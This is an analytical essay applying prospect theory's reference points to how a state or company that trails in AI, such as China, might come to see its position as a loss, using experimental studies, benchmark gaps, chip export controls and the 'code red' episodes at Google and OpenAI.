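# How a state or company behind in AI might come to see its position as a loss

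## What a reference point is, and what it means to be behind in AI

A reference point is the level from which a decision-maker counts outcomes as gains or losses. The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They argued that people judge a choice by the change it would bring from a level they treat as normal, rather than by the wealth it would leave them with, as economists had mostly assumed. They also argued that people below that level often take risks they would refuse above it. Political scientists later used the theory to explain why governments gamble. *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (Levy 2003) surveys that work and its methodological problems.

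A trailing power (a state or company behind a rival in AI, on whatever dimension is under discussion) can accept its position or gamble to change it, for example by cutting safety work to catch up or by sabotaging a rival's data centre. How attractive the gamble looks may depend on whether the trailing power sees its position as a loss, and that depends on its reference point. The reference point could be its current position, the parity it once had, the standing it expected to reach, or the rival's own advance.

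### How prospect theory works

Most later work uses numbers from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, none with special training in decision theory, for three one-hour sessions each. On a typical trial, a computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance to win $150 and a 75% chance to win $50, next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then repeated the choices with seven more closely spaced amounts. The point where the student switched between the gamble and the sure amount gave the gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed outcome a person values as much as the gamble.

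From these choices Tversky and Kahneman estimated two functions. The value function converts a gain or loss x, counted from the reference point, into felt value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. Winning $100 adds about 58 units of value, while losing $100 subtracts about 129. The exponent 0.88 expresses diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before. The first $100 lost subtracts 129 units and the second only 109, so someone who has already lost $100 has somewhat less to fear from losing another. Diminishing sensitivity therefore favours gambling when people face losses.

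The weighting function replaces a probability p with the weight that p carries in the decision:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses

Probability weighting means that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Under this formula, a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.11, an even chance 0.45 and a 95% chance 0.85. For gains, the corresponding weights are 0.13, 0.42 and 0.79.

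The value of a gamble with one gain and one loss is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its own weight. If both outcomes are losses, the worse one gets the weight of its probability, w(p), and the milder one gets the remainder, 1 − w(p). Two gains work the same way, with the larger gain getting w(p). Gambles and sure things can then be ranked on a single scale.

The formulas don't set the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman describe an earlier phase of the choice, framing, in which a person settles what counts as a gain and what as a loss, and they acknowledge that no formal theory of framing exists. The frame can make the same outcome good or bad. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, give the example of an employee who expected a salary of $50,000 and sees receiving $40,000 as a loss. A colleague who expected $30,000 would see the same $40,000 as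 a gain. Under the 1992 formula, with money in units of $1,000, the salary is worth about −17 to the disappointed employee and about +8 to the colleague.

The reference point also affects how much risk a person will take. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who faces a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can buy full insurance for $55. If she had expected to pay nothing, the premium is a sure loss, and diminishing sensitivity leads her to decline it. If she had expected to pay the $55, the premium feels like neither a gain nor a loss, while going uninsured means an even chance of ending up $45 worse off or $55 better off than she expected. Because losses count about twice as much as gains, she buys the insurance.

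### Why a loss does not always lead to a gamble

A popular summary of prospect theory holds that people gamble when they are losing. This is too simple, and the error matters for a trailing power. The loss domain is the situation of a decision-maker whose current position lies below the reference point. Risk acceptance, preferring a gamble to a certain outcome equal to the gamble's average result, is a separate thing, and the 1992 experiment shows the two coming apart. The median certainty equivalents for gambles on $100 were these:

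| Gamble | Average result | Median certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | +$5 | +$14 | Takes risk |
| 95% chance to win $100 | +$95 | +$78 | Avoids risk |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids risk |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Takes risk |

Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it. When the chance of loss was 10% or less, the students made the cautious choice 80% of the time. Like insurance customers, they would pay more than the average cost of an unlikely loss to be rid of it. So a power that already sees its position as a loss may still refuse a gamble whose main feature is a small chance of catastrophe. The formula is a weak guide to the rarest disasters, though. Tversky and Kahneman report that it fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but warn that people may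 greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

The appetite for risk when losses are likely is also modest. The median student considered an even chance of losing $100 just as bad as a sure loss of $42, although the gamble loses $50 on average. That student would gamble to avoid a sure loss of $45 but would accept a sure loss of $40.

Whether someone who is behind takes a gamble also depends on where it could leave them. People exactly at their reference point are very cautious about bets that could go either way. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted a possible win of $202. Suppose someone has just lost $50 and still counts from the level before the loss. By the 1992 formulas, staying put is worth −70. An even chance of winning or losing another $50 leads either back to the reference point or to a total loss of $100. It is worth −59, so this person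 takes the bet. An even chance of winning or losing $200 is worth −97, so they decline. Both bets average zero, but much of the larger one's possible gain lies above the reference point, where each dollar counts for less than half as much as it does just below.

If the same person accepts the loss and measures gains and losses from the new, lower level, even the $50 bet becomes unattractive, because staying put is then worth zero and the bet about −19.

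In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people get satisfaction both from what they have and from how it compares with a reference point. For very large gambles, they find that under reasonable conditions the comparison has only a minor effect and ordinary risk aversion takes over. The stakes in the 1992 experiment went up to $400, and the students received a flat fee whatever they chose. A decision that puts a country's security at risk is far outside that range, which is one of several reasons to doubt that the theory applies to governments.

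### Who trails in AI, and by how much

People usually measure how far behind a state or company is by how many months ago the leader had the capabilities it has now. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data up to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

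Estimates from late 2026 are similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind on public release dates, and adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American labs. Those labs have roughly 16 times the computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese labs close about half of that gap through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. A good part of China's current position therefore depends on access that American companies are trying to shut off.

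The gap between leading Chinese and American models narrowed and then widened during the year. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which leading Chinese models matched closed American models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. That month, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released new models, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial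 Analysis had changed its method shortly before, which accounts for some of that gap. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach as much as nine months, and attributes this to tighter rules on renting chips abroad and American labs' defences against distillation.

Estimates of the gap vary more in percentages than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In the same month, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% above GLM-5.2, then the strongest Chinese model. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The November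 scores of 65 and 47 put the Chinese model about 28% below the American one. These figures come from different sets of tests, and a percentage of a benchmark average has no fixed meaning outside the benchmark. Months are a slightly more reliable measure, though a lag of seven months also means more when the frontier is moving quickly.

Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose analysis the Hindustan Times article describes, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are kept secret. He attributes the difference to Chinese labs training their models towards the public tests, possibly without meaning to. Private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles new problems, so the larger estimate is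 probably more accurate.

Another comparison is between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which companies sell as a service. It overlaps with the contest between countries because most leading Chinese labs publish their weights. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Barry measured only cyber skills, though Tom's Hardware reports the figure as a gap in general intelligence. China leads among open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was probably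 the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, but behind the American frontier.

Models that are behind overall can lead on a narrow enough task. In November an Israeli security firm tested how well seven models could find planted flaws in web applications. Two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat the five American ones, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The evidence is thin, because the firm built the test around its own product, ran each model only three times and included no Anthropic model.

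China looks further behind in money and hardware than in test scores. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, in part because it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. A finance ministry and an army might reasonably use different measures to judge how far behind they are.

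Companies trail one another by much less than countries do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. One release can change the order when gaps are this small, so a company's leaders may see a small deficit as temporary, whereas a government that is short of chips has reason to think its deficit will last.

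### Two powers on one index

To set aside disagreements over how to measure who is ahead, suppose a single index measures the security and income that a power draws from AI. The trailing power scores 40 and its rival scores 60. The total is not fixed, so both scores can rise if AI makes both economies richer, and both can fall after a war or a serious accident.

The trailing power has a history and a plan. It was once level with its rival, when both stood at 50, and its own target for today was 55. The rival, meanwhile, is still climbing and may be heading for 80. That gives the trailing power four places to count from:

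| Reference point | What the trailing power compares itself with | Level on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | What it has now | 40 |
| Past parity | The time when it was level with its rival | 50 |
| Expected standing | The position it planned to have reached | 55 |
| Rival's trajectory | Where the rival is, and where it may be going | 60 now, perhaps 80 |

The numbers are invented. They don't measure China, the United States or any company, and they are unrelated to the benchmark scores of 47 and 65. The index measures what a power gets out of AI, which a test score captures only in part. The trailing power has 40 points in every row of the table.

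## The current position and past parity as reference points

Under the 1992 value function, staying put is worth zero to the trailing power on the index if it measures from its current position of 40, so it sees no loss, but −17 if it measures from past parity, at 50.

Past parity was once the current position, so which one a power uses as its reference point depends on how far and how fast that point moves after a setback. If it drops from 50 to 40 along with the power's position, the power has adapted and is out of the loss domain. If it stays at 50, the power is in the loss domain until its position or its reference point changes. Most of the experimental evidence suggests that the reference point stops somewhere in between.

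### Which reference point people use

In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) tried to infer people's reference points from their choices alone. They paid 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 50 lei each, about $4, to take part. Each person made 70 choices between two gambles with up to four possible payoffs, all positive, and had a one-in-three chance of playing one of those choices for real. Those who did won 330 lei on average, more than half a week's average salary in Moldova.

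Baillon and colleagues compared six rules for setting the reference point. Their example is a choice between gamble A, an even chance of 100 or nothing, and gamble B, a 25% chance of 75 and a 75% chance of 25. The table gives the reference point under each rule and the estimated share of people who followed that rule.

| Rule | Reference point in the example | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo: what the person already has | 0 | 30% |
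| Security level: the best payoff the person can be sure of | 25 | 30% |
| The smaller of the two top prizes | 75 | 10% |
| The single most likely payoff | 25 | 1% |
| The average result of each gamble | 50 for A, 37.5 for B | 6% |
| The gamble itself, so that each payoff competes with the others it could have produced | All the payoffs of A, or of B | 20% |

The shares are separate median estimates, so they don't add up to exactly 100%. Baillon and colleagues estimated them by fitting one general model of choice to everybody. They kept its other formulas the same for all six rules so that no rule could fit better just because it had a more flexible value function. They could match 107 of the 139 people to one rule with reasonable confidence, and about 70% of those used the status quo or the security level. The model also predicted about 70% of the choices that were not used to fit it, which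 is as good as anyone could expect, since people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

The share of people using each rule is less certain than the ranking of the rules. When Baillon and colleagues dropped probability weighting from the two rules that give each gamble its own reference point, the security level's share rose from 30% to 44%. But the status quo and the security level were still the two most common rules in every version that gave stable results, together accounting for 60% to 75% of people.

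For a trailing power, the security level could differ from the current position. If holding still guarantees 40 points, the two coincide. But the rival might use its lead to push the trailing power down to 30 whatever it does, and then 30 is all it can be sure of. Counting from 30, it would see its present 40 as a gain and would probably be wary of gambles that could cost it those ten points. (Another power's promise could raise the security level, which is the point of offering a guaranteed share.)

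The Moldovan experiment provides much less evidence about past parity. Its participants had no higher earlier position to compare with their current one. Their status quo was a fee they had just earned, and since every payoff was positive, nobody who used the fee as a reference point could lose anything. Baillon and colleagues write that they tested no rule based on earlier choices, because they would have had to decide how far back people look and how they update their reference points. So their result isn't evidence that people forget past levels.

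### How much leaders mind losing what they have

A power that has adapted to 40 can still lose points from there, and how hard it will fight to keep them depends on its loss aversion. Most estimates of loss aversion come from students, and heads of government might well differ. Gould and Rablen (2018), in *Are World Leaders Loss Averse?*, studied this question using the Treaty of Lisbon, which European Union leaders negotiated in 2007. They looked at the thresholds for a majority in the Council of Ministers, where the member states' governments vote on laws. A proposal passes if at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, support it, or if no more than three countries oppose it.

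High thresholds make it easier to block a proposal and harder to pass one. Leaders who feel losses strongly should want high thresholds, since blocking is how a country protects itself from a law that would harm it. Gould and Rablen express a country's expected benefit from a voting rule in roughly this way:

benefit = P(a helpful proposal passes) × G − λ × P(a harmful proposal passes) × H

G is the value of a helpful proposal, H the loss from a harmful one, and λ (lambda) the loss aversion coefficient, which was 2.25 in the 1992 experiment. The model treats the treaty as the outcome of a bargain between 27 countries that would have fallen back on unanimity if the talks had failed. The model's bargain strikes the same balance between blocking and passing as the real treaty when λ is 4.4, nearly double the usual estimate. Axel Moberg, a member of the Swedish delegation, similarly recalled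 that governments were mostly concerned with their ability to block decisions.

The number is not very reliable. In the formula, λ and H appear only as a product, and Gould and Rablen assume that a harmful law hurts a country exactly as much as a helpful one benefits it. If the harm were 4.4 times the benefit, leaders with no loss aversion would have chosen the same thresholds.

The Lisbon rule also makes blocking very hard. By Gould and Rablen's measure, a country's power to block proposals is less than half a percent of its power to get them passed. They infer loss aversion only because, in their model, leaders without it would choose a rule that makes blocking even harder. The model predicts that 0.023% of proposals would fail under the Lisbon rule and fewer than 0.0001% under that other rule. Such a small difference is weak evidence of loss aversion, particularly as it also depends on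 the assumption that any given country benefits from about 97% of proposals. No proposal failed in the votes they used to estimate that figure, partly because the European Commission tends to propose only what it expects to pass. Their September 2018 draft still has "TBC" in place of several results.

Gould and Rablen also assume that leaders measure gains and losses from the status quo. So even a reliable estimate would show only how strongly leaders react to losses from their current position, not whether they still measure from a past one.

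### How quickly a reference point moves

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, measured how far people's reference points move after a gain or a loss. They asked students at Ohio State University to imagine that they had bought a share for $30 and that it had risen to $36 a month later. The students then said what price this month would make them just as happy as the rise to $36 had made them last month, and the average answer was $40.24. If pleasure depends on the distance from the reference point, their reference point must have moved up by $4.24. Other students imagined a fall from $30 to $24 and said a price of $21.49 would make them as sad again. By the same reasoning, their reference point had moved down by only $2.51, or 42% of the $6 loss.

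Arkes and colleagues suggest that people reset their reference point more after gains than after losses because this makes them feel better. By the 1992 formulas, two separate losses of $50 are worth −141 and a single loss of $100 only −129. Someone who resets after a loss and then loses again therefore suffers more than someone who keeps counting from the start. Resetting after a gain, by contrast, lets a person enjoy the next gain in full. Presumably people are too realistic to ignore a loss altogether.

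Another version used real money. A hundred students each held a share bought at $20 that had moved to $26 or $14 and would next move up or down by $4. Each student named the lowest price at which they would sell before the next move, which reveals their reference point. Under the 1992 value function, without probability weighting, a student whose share had fallen to $14 but who still counted from $20 would ask for about $14.20, because the gamble offers a chance to win back some of the loss. A student who had adapted to $14 would sell for about $13.10.

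*A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2008) repeated both methods with students in China, South Korea and the United States. The table shows how far the reference point moved after a change of $6.

| Experiment | After a $6 gain | After a $6 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, US students (2007) | $4.24 | $2.51 |
| Trading for money, US students (2007) | $5.75 | $5.13 |
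| Questionnaire, US students (2008) | $3.63 | $2.56 |
| Questionnaire, Chinese and Korean students (2008) | $6.15 | $4.21 |
| Trading for money, US students (2008) | $6.62 | $4.92 |
| Trading for money, Chinese and Korean students (2008) | $6.65 | $5.54 |

People adapted more to gains than to losses in every row. The extent of their adaptation to losses is far less certain, ranging from about 40% to over 90%. The trading figures look more complete but depend on a doubtful assumption. Arkes and colleagues had to assume a value function to turn selling prices into reference points, and with the usual exponents most of the 2008 answers had no solution. They used 0.5 instead (and 0.2 in 2007), which bends the curve much more sharply than the 0.88 of the 1992 experiment. Some of the resulting reference points lie beyond the share's current price, which is hard to interpret. The questionnaire needs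 no such assumption, but its respondents had no money at stake.

The two methods give very different values for the trailing power's position on the index. If it adapts to the drop from 50 to 40 as the American students did in the first questionnaire, its reference point is 45.8 and its position is worth about −11. If it adapts as they did in the first trading experiment, its reference point is 41.4 and its position is worth about −3, a loss too small to cause much grievance.

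Jack Levy, who wrote *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science*, has argued that states, like people, adjust to gains faster than to losses. When one state takes something from another, the winner soon regards it as its own, while the loser still does too. Both then treat possessing it as their reference point, and both may take risks to keep it or get it back. Egypt, for example, lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in 1967 and went to war in 1973 partly to recover it. But a state can feel a loss for decades without taking such a risk. France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and continued to mourn them, yet it did not start a war to recover them in the following four decades.

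Governments may adapt to a loss more slowly than students adapt to a fall in a share price, because schools, monuments and veterans' associations keep the loss in public view and politicians gain from promising to reverse it. But nobody has measured a government's reference point the way Arkes and colleagues measured students', so Levy's claim rests on historical cases that allow more than one reading.

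### Chip controls: losing something already held

Until 2022, Chinese companies could buy the same AI chips as American companies, mostly from the American company Nvidia. In October of that year, the US Commerce Department effectively barred sales to China of the most powerful of these chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed two slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, which the US government barred a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less computing power, but the government restricted it in April 2025. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero.

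By then the US government had begun to reverse course. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25%.

Chip access is a better example of a lost possession than the quality of Chinese models, because Chinese buyers had it before the controls. Suppose their access fell from 50 to 40, and their reference point moved 42% of the way down, as in the first questionnaire, to 45.8. If Washington then restored half of what it had taken, access would rise to 45, still slightly below the reference point. The buyers would be better off than before the restoration but would still feel a loss. Washington cut access in 2022, 2023 and 2025, so they may not have adapted to one cut before the next.

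Whether China still sees a loss depends partly on what it thinks it lost. The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100 and more memory, so someone who compares with 2022 could say that the December decision restored the lost access. But in 2022 Chinese companies could buy the same chips as American companies, and by the end of 2025 American companies were buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump excluded from the decision. Measured by equality, the loss remained, and it will grow with each new generation that American companies can buy and Chinese companies can't. So part of what looks like attachment to past parity is a comparison with the rival.

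Beijing's reaction to the partial reopening of chip sales offers some evidence about when a state starts to treat lost access as its normal position. Prospect theory gives a recovered loss roughly twice the weight of an ordinary gain, so a government that still measured its access against 2022 should have welcomed the chips. Instead, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that the H200 was not permitted. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large companies.

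One reading is that the government no longer uses 2022 as its reference point and now judges chips by whether China can make them. Its behaviour also has simpler explanations. The H20 was too weak to restore much of what China had lost, after three cutoffs by Washington China has reason to fear a fourth, and holding back foreign chips protects Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Companies need not share their government's reference point, and ByteDance and Alibaba seem not to. Reuters reported that both were keen to order the H200 as soon as Trump announced the change. They had built their products on Nvidia's chips and may well still regard the access they had in 2022 as normal.

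The timing of Beijing's sharpest response also fits adaptation. For most of three years it met the restrictions with subsidies for its own chip industry and narrower export controls of its own. At the end of September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that go into magnets, motors and many weapons. By the end of October each side had agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. A power that had adjusted to its old losses would put up with them and hit back at a new one, as China did. But a government that only wanted to deter further restrictions would do the same, since retaliation probably has a better chance of getting a new rule withdrawn than an old one.

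### The alarms at Google and OpenAI

Google's reaction to ChatGPT shows how a company can respond in the first few weeks after a setback, before it has had time to adapt. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within three weeks The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had lost very little at that point. It still dominated internet search, and its own researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on. But it stood to lose its search business, and, at least in the public's eyes, it had already lost its place as the leading company in AI.

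Google's attitude to risk changed quickly. In December 2022, according to CNBC, its executives told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because a faulty chatbot would damage its reputation. In January, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to recalibrate the risk it would accept when releasing AI. In February, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained a factual error about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

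This looks like a company that judged its position against its recent standing and took a risk to regain it. But a company that had only learned something new could act the same way. ChatGPT showed that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, so releasing one had less of a downside than Google had thought.

Google could have taken its current position as its reference point and still felt threatened, because it could no longer stay there. If doing nothing leads to decline, even a company that has fully adapted to its current position faces a choice among losses, and diminishing sensitivity can make it gamble. Using the current position as the reference point calms a company only when that position is safe.

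Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to very good reviews, and at the start of December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI was doing well judged by its current position, since ChatGPT had more users than any rival, with over 800 million a week by OpenAI's count. It had lost much only in comparison with its lead in 2023, when for about a year no other company had a model as good as GPT-4.

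Altman's response was in one respect the opposite of Google's, because he gave up new bets to protect the main product. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and moved people to improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days after the memo, and Altman told CNBC that day that he expected the code red to end by January. An alarm that lasts only a few weeks suggests either that the reference point moved quickly or that OpenAI thought it had caught up. The second explanation is at least as likely, since the leading companies are so close together.

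### Did China have parity to lose?

China has probably never had parity in frontier language models. Epoch AI's data show no Chinese model at the frontier since 2023, and before that the leading systems came from OpenAI and Google. China led in some narrower fields. Around 2018, for example, Chinese companies such as Yitu ranked at or near the top of the US government's face recognition tests. The clearest case of past parity is the right Chinese companies once had to buy the same chips as American companies.

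People may use parity as a reference point without having reached it. In a share-trading experiment by Uri Gneezy, which Arkes and colleagues discuss, people sold as though their reference point was the highest price a share had reached. Arkes and colleagues note that this would happen if reference points rise quickly after gains and fall slowly after losses, because after enough ups and downs they drift towards the peak. China may have been closest to parity only recently, since the gap narrowed in the summer of 2026 and had widened again by late November. If officials had got used to near-parity by then, they would feel the setback more than the steady lag of earlier years, even though China was no further behind than in 2024 or 2025. This is a guess, because there is no direct evidence of what Chinese officials expected or felt.

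Many Chinese leaders also refer to the much earlier century of humiliation. This is official history's name for the period between the First Opium War, which began in 1839, and the Communist victory in 1949, when foreign powers with better technology forced their terms on China. A familiar slogan is that the backward get beaten. A more specific memory is of losing access to technology in 1960, when the Soviet Union withdrew the experts who were helping China build its industry and its nuclear programme. China tested its first atomic bomb four years later without them. In 2018 Xi Jinping told a meeting of scientists that China could not get the most important technologies by asking for them or buying them.

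This history can supply two reference points. A leader who compares today's China with the country of 1949 sees an enormous gain, and has reason to avoid gambles that could reverse it. If the comparison is instead with China before the Opium Wars, when it was one of the richest and most powerful states in the world, the leader sees a loss that China has not yet recovered. The official aim of "national rejuvenation" suggests the second reference point, since it implies a return to an earlier standing. China has spent heavily for years on making its own chips, which would be consistent with either.

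Neither comparison depends much on how many months Chinese models are behind. A memory that schools and anniversaries renew every year may keep a government in the loss domain for generations, but that memory was present both when the gap was four months and when it was fourteen. It could explain a lasting willingness to spend heavily on catching up, but not why a government would take a dangerous risk in one year and not in the year before.

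## Expected future standing as the reference point

Plans and forecasts change much more often than national memories do, so a reference point taken from the future could explain why a government takes a risk in one year and not in the year before. That reference point could be an expectation, meaning what a power believed would happen, or a goal, meaning what it set out to achieve. The trailing power on the index might have aimed for 55 points while privately expecting 45. By the 1992 value function, its 40 points are worth −24 measured from the goal but only −9 measured from the expectation.

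### Recent beliefs as the reference point

The theory that Kőszegi and Rabin developed uses expectations. A person whose reference point is r gets this much satisfaction from an amount of wealth w:

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

Here m(w) is the ordinary value of the wealth w. The function μ (mu) adds the sense of gain or loss from comparing that wealth with r, and it has the same general shape as prospect theory's value function. The reference point r is what the person recently expected to get, from when she first thought about the outcome until shortly before it arrived.

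People are often unsure what they will get. Someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 has gained compared with $0 and lost compared with $100. In the model she feels both, with the gain weighted by how likely she thought $0 was and the loss by how likely she thought $100 was. A power therefore feels a failure less if it thought beforehand that it might fail. If the trailing power had been certain of 55, ending up at 40 would be worth −24, but if it had thought 55 and 40 equally likely, ending up at 40 would be worth half that, or −12.

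Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that people's beliefs are accurate, even about their own behaviour. A person can expect to follow a plan only if she will in fact follow it when the time comes. This is a strong assumption for a government, since official plans are often optimistic.

The theory's predictions depend on whether a risk comes as a surprise. Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with a hypothetical person who faces an even chance of ending up with $999,900 or $1,000,100. The table shows the most she would pay to avoid the gamble, depending on what she had expected.

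| What she had expected | Most she would pay to avoid the gamble |
|---|---|
| Exactly $1,000,000 | $9 |
| Exactly $1,000,100 | Nothing: she would want $33 more than its average to give it up |
| Anything from $990,000 to $1,010,000 | 2 cents |
| The gamble, and the chance to insure against it | $48 |

Someone who had counted on the best outcome prefers to keep the gamble, because accepting its average value instead would mean a certain loss. Someone who expected the risk has planned to pay for insurance, as in the $55 example. Someone who was prepared for large swings hardly cares about a small one.

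A trailing power should therefore be most tempted to gamble when its lag comes as a surprise. Kőszegi and Rabin make a similar point about investors. People who expected to make money on a house or a share will take risks when it loses value instead, while someone who knowingly bought a very risky share is less willing to take chances to break even. But in their model, expectations matter little when the stakes are large. A hypothetical person facing an even chance of $500,000 or $1.5 million would pay between $128,000 and $139,000 to avoid the gamble, whatever she had expected.

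### The evidence on expectations

Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits the theory. In *Family Violence and Football*, Card and Dahl (2011) found that police reports of men attacking their wives or girlfriends rose by about 10% when the local American football team lost a game that bookmakers had expected it to win. Losses in games expected to be close had little effect.

The laboratory results are much less consistent. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, studied why people who receive a mug are reluctant to swap it for a pen. They treated the two objects alike except for how likely people were to own each one, and found no sign that expectations alone could produce the reluctance. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, varied how much people expected to earn from a tedious task. The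 theory implies that effort should move steadily in one direction as expectations rise, but effort didn't. In the Moldovan experiment, only about a fifth of people seemed to use the whole gamble as their reference point.

Defenders of the theory have two main replies. One is that beliefs need time to sink in. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, points out that people in these experiments often have about five minutes to get used to a new expectation. He repeated earlier experiments but had participants watch and take part in repeated demonstrations of the odds. Behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions in two experiments on swapping objects, with 480 people, but not in two on effort, with 247 people.

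The other reply is that people differ in how they weigh losses against gains. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,524 people and estimated that about a quarter were gain-seeking, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses. The theory predicts that these people will respond to expectations in the opposite way from everyone else, so averaging everyone together can hide the effect.

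One experiment on swapping objects tested whether people's expectations set their reference point. Some participants knew there was a 50% chance that they would have to swap their object whatever they chose. The theory predicts that this makes loss-averse people more willing to swap, because they no longer count on keeping what they have. On average it made no difference. But the more loss-averse people were, the more it increased their willingness to swap, and it made gain-seeking people less willing.

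In the other experiment, people chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line, and otherwise received either $20 or nothing, however much they did. They offered about 26% more work when the $20 was likely than when it was unlikely. Gain-seeking people also offered more, though the increase was smaller, which contradicts the theory. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that something besides expectations also affects behaviour.

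Expectations seem to affect the reference point, but less reliably than the theory requires. The sinking-in hypothesis makes this effect more plausible for governments, because they live with their plans for years. Differences between people make the theory harder to apply, because a government led by a gain-seeking person might react to a disappointment in the opposite way from what the theory predicts for most people.

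### Goals as reference points

People can also fall short of something they never expected to reach. *Goals as Reference Points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999) argued that a goal divides outcomes into gains and losses, just as the status quo does in prospect theory. Jason Collins's *Reference dependence* explains the idea with one of the paper's problems, about two women who usually do 25 sit-ups. Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, exhausted, after 35. Sally should feel good and Trish bad, though both did ten more than usual. Each is four sit-ups from her goal, but under the 1992 value function Sally's result is worth about +3 and Trish's about −8 because of loss aversion.

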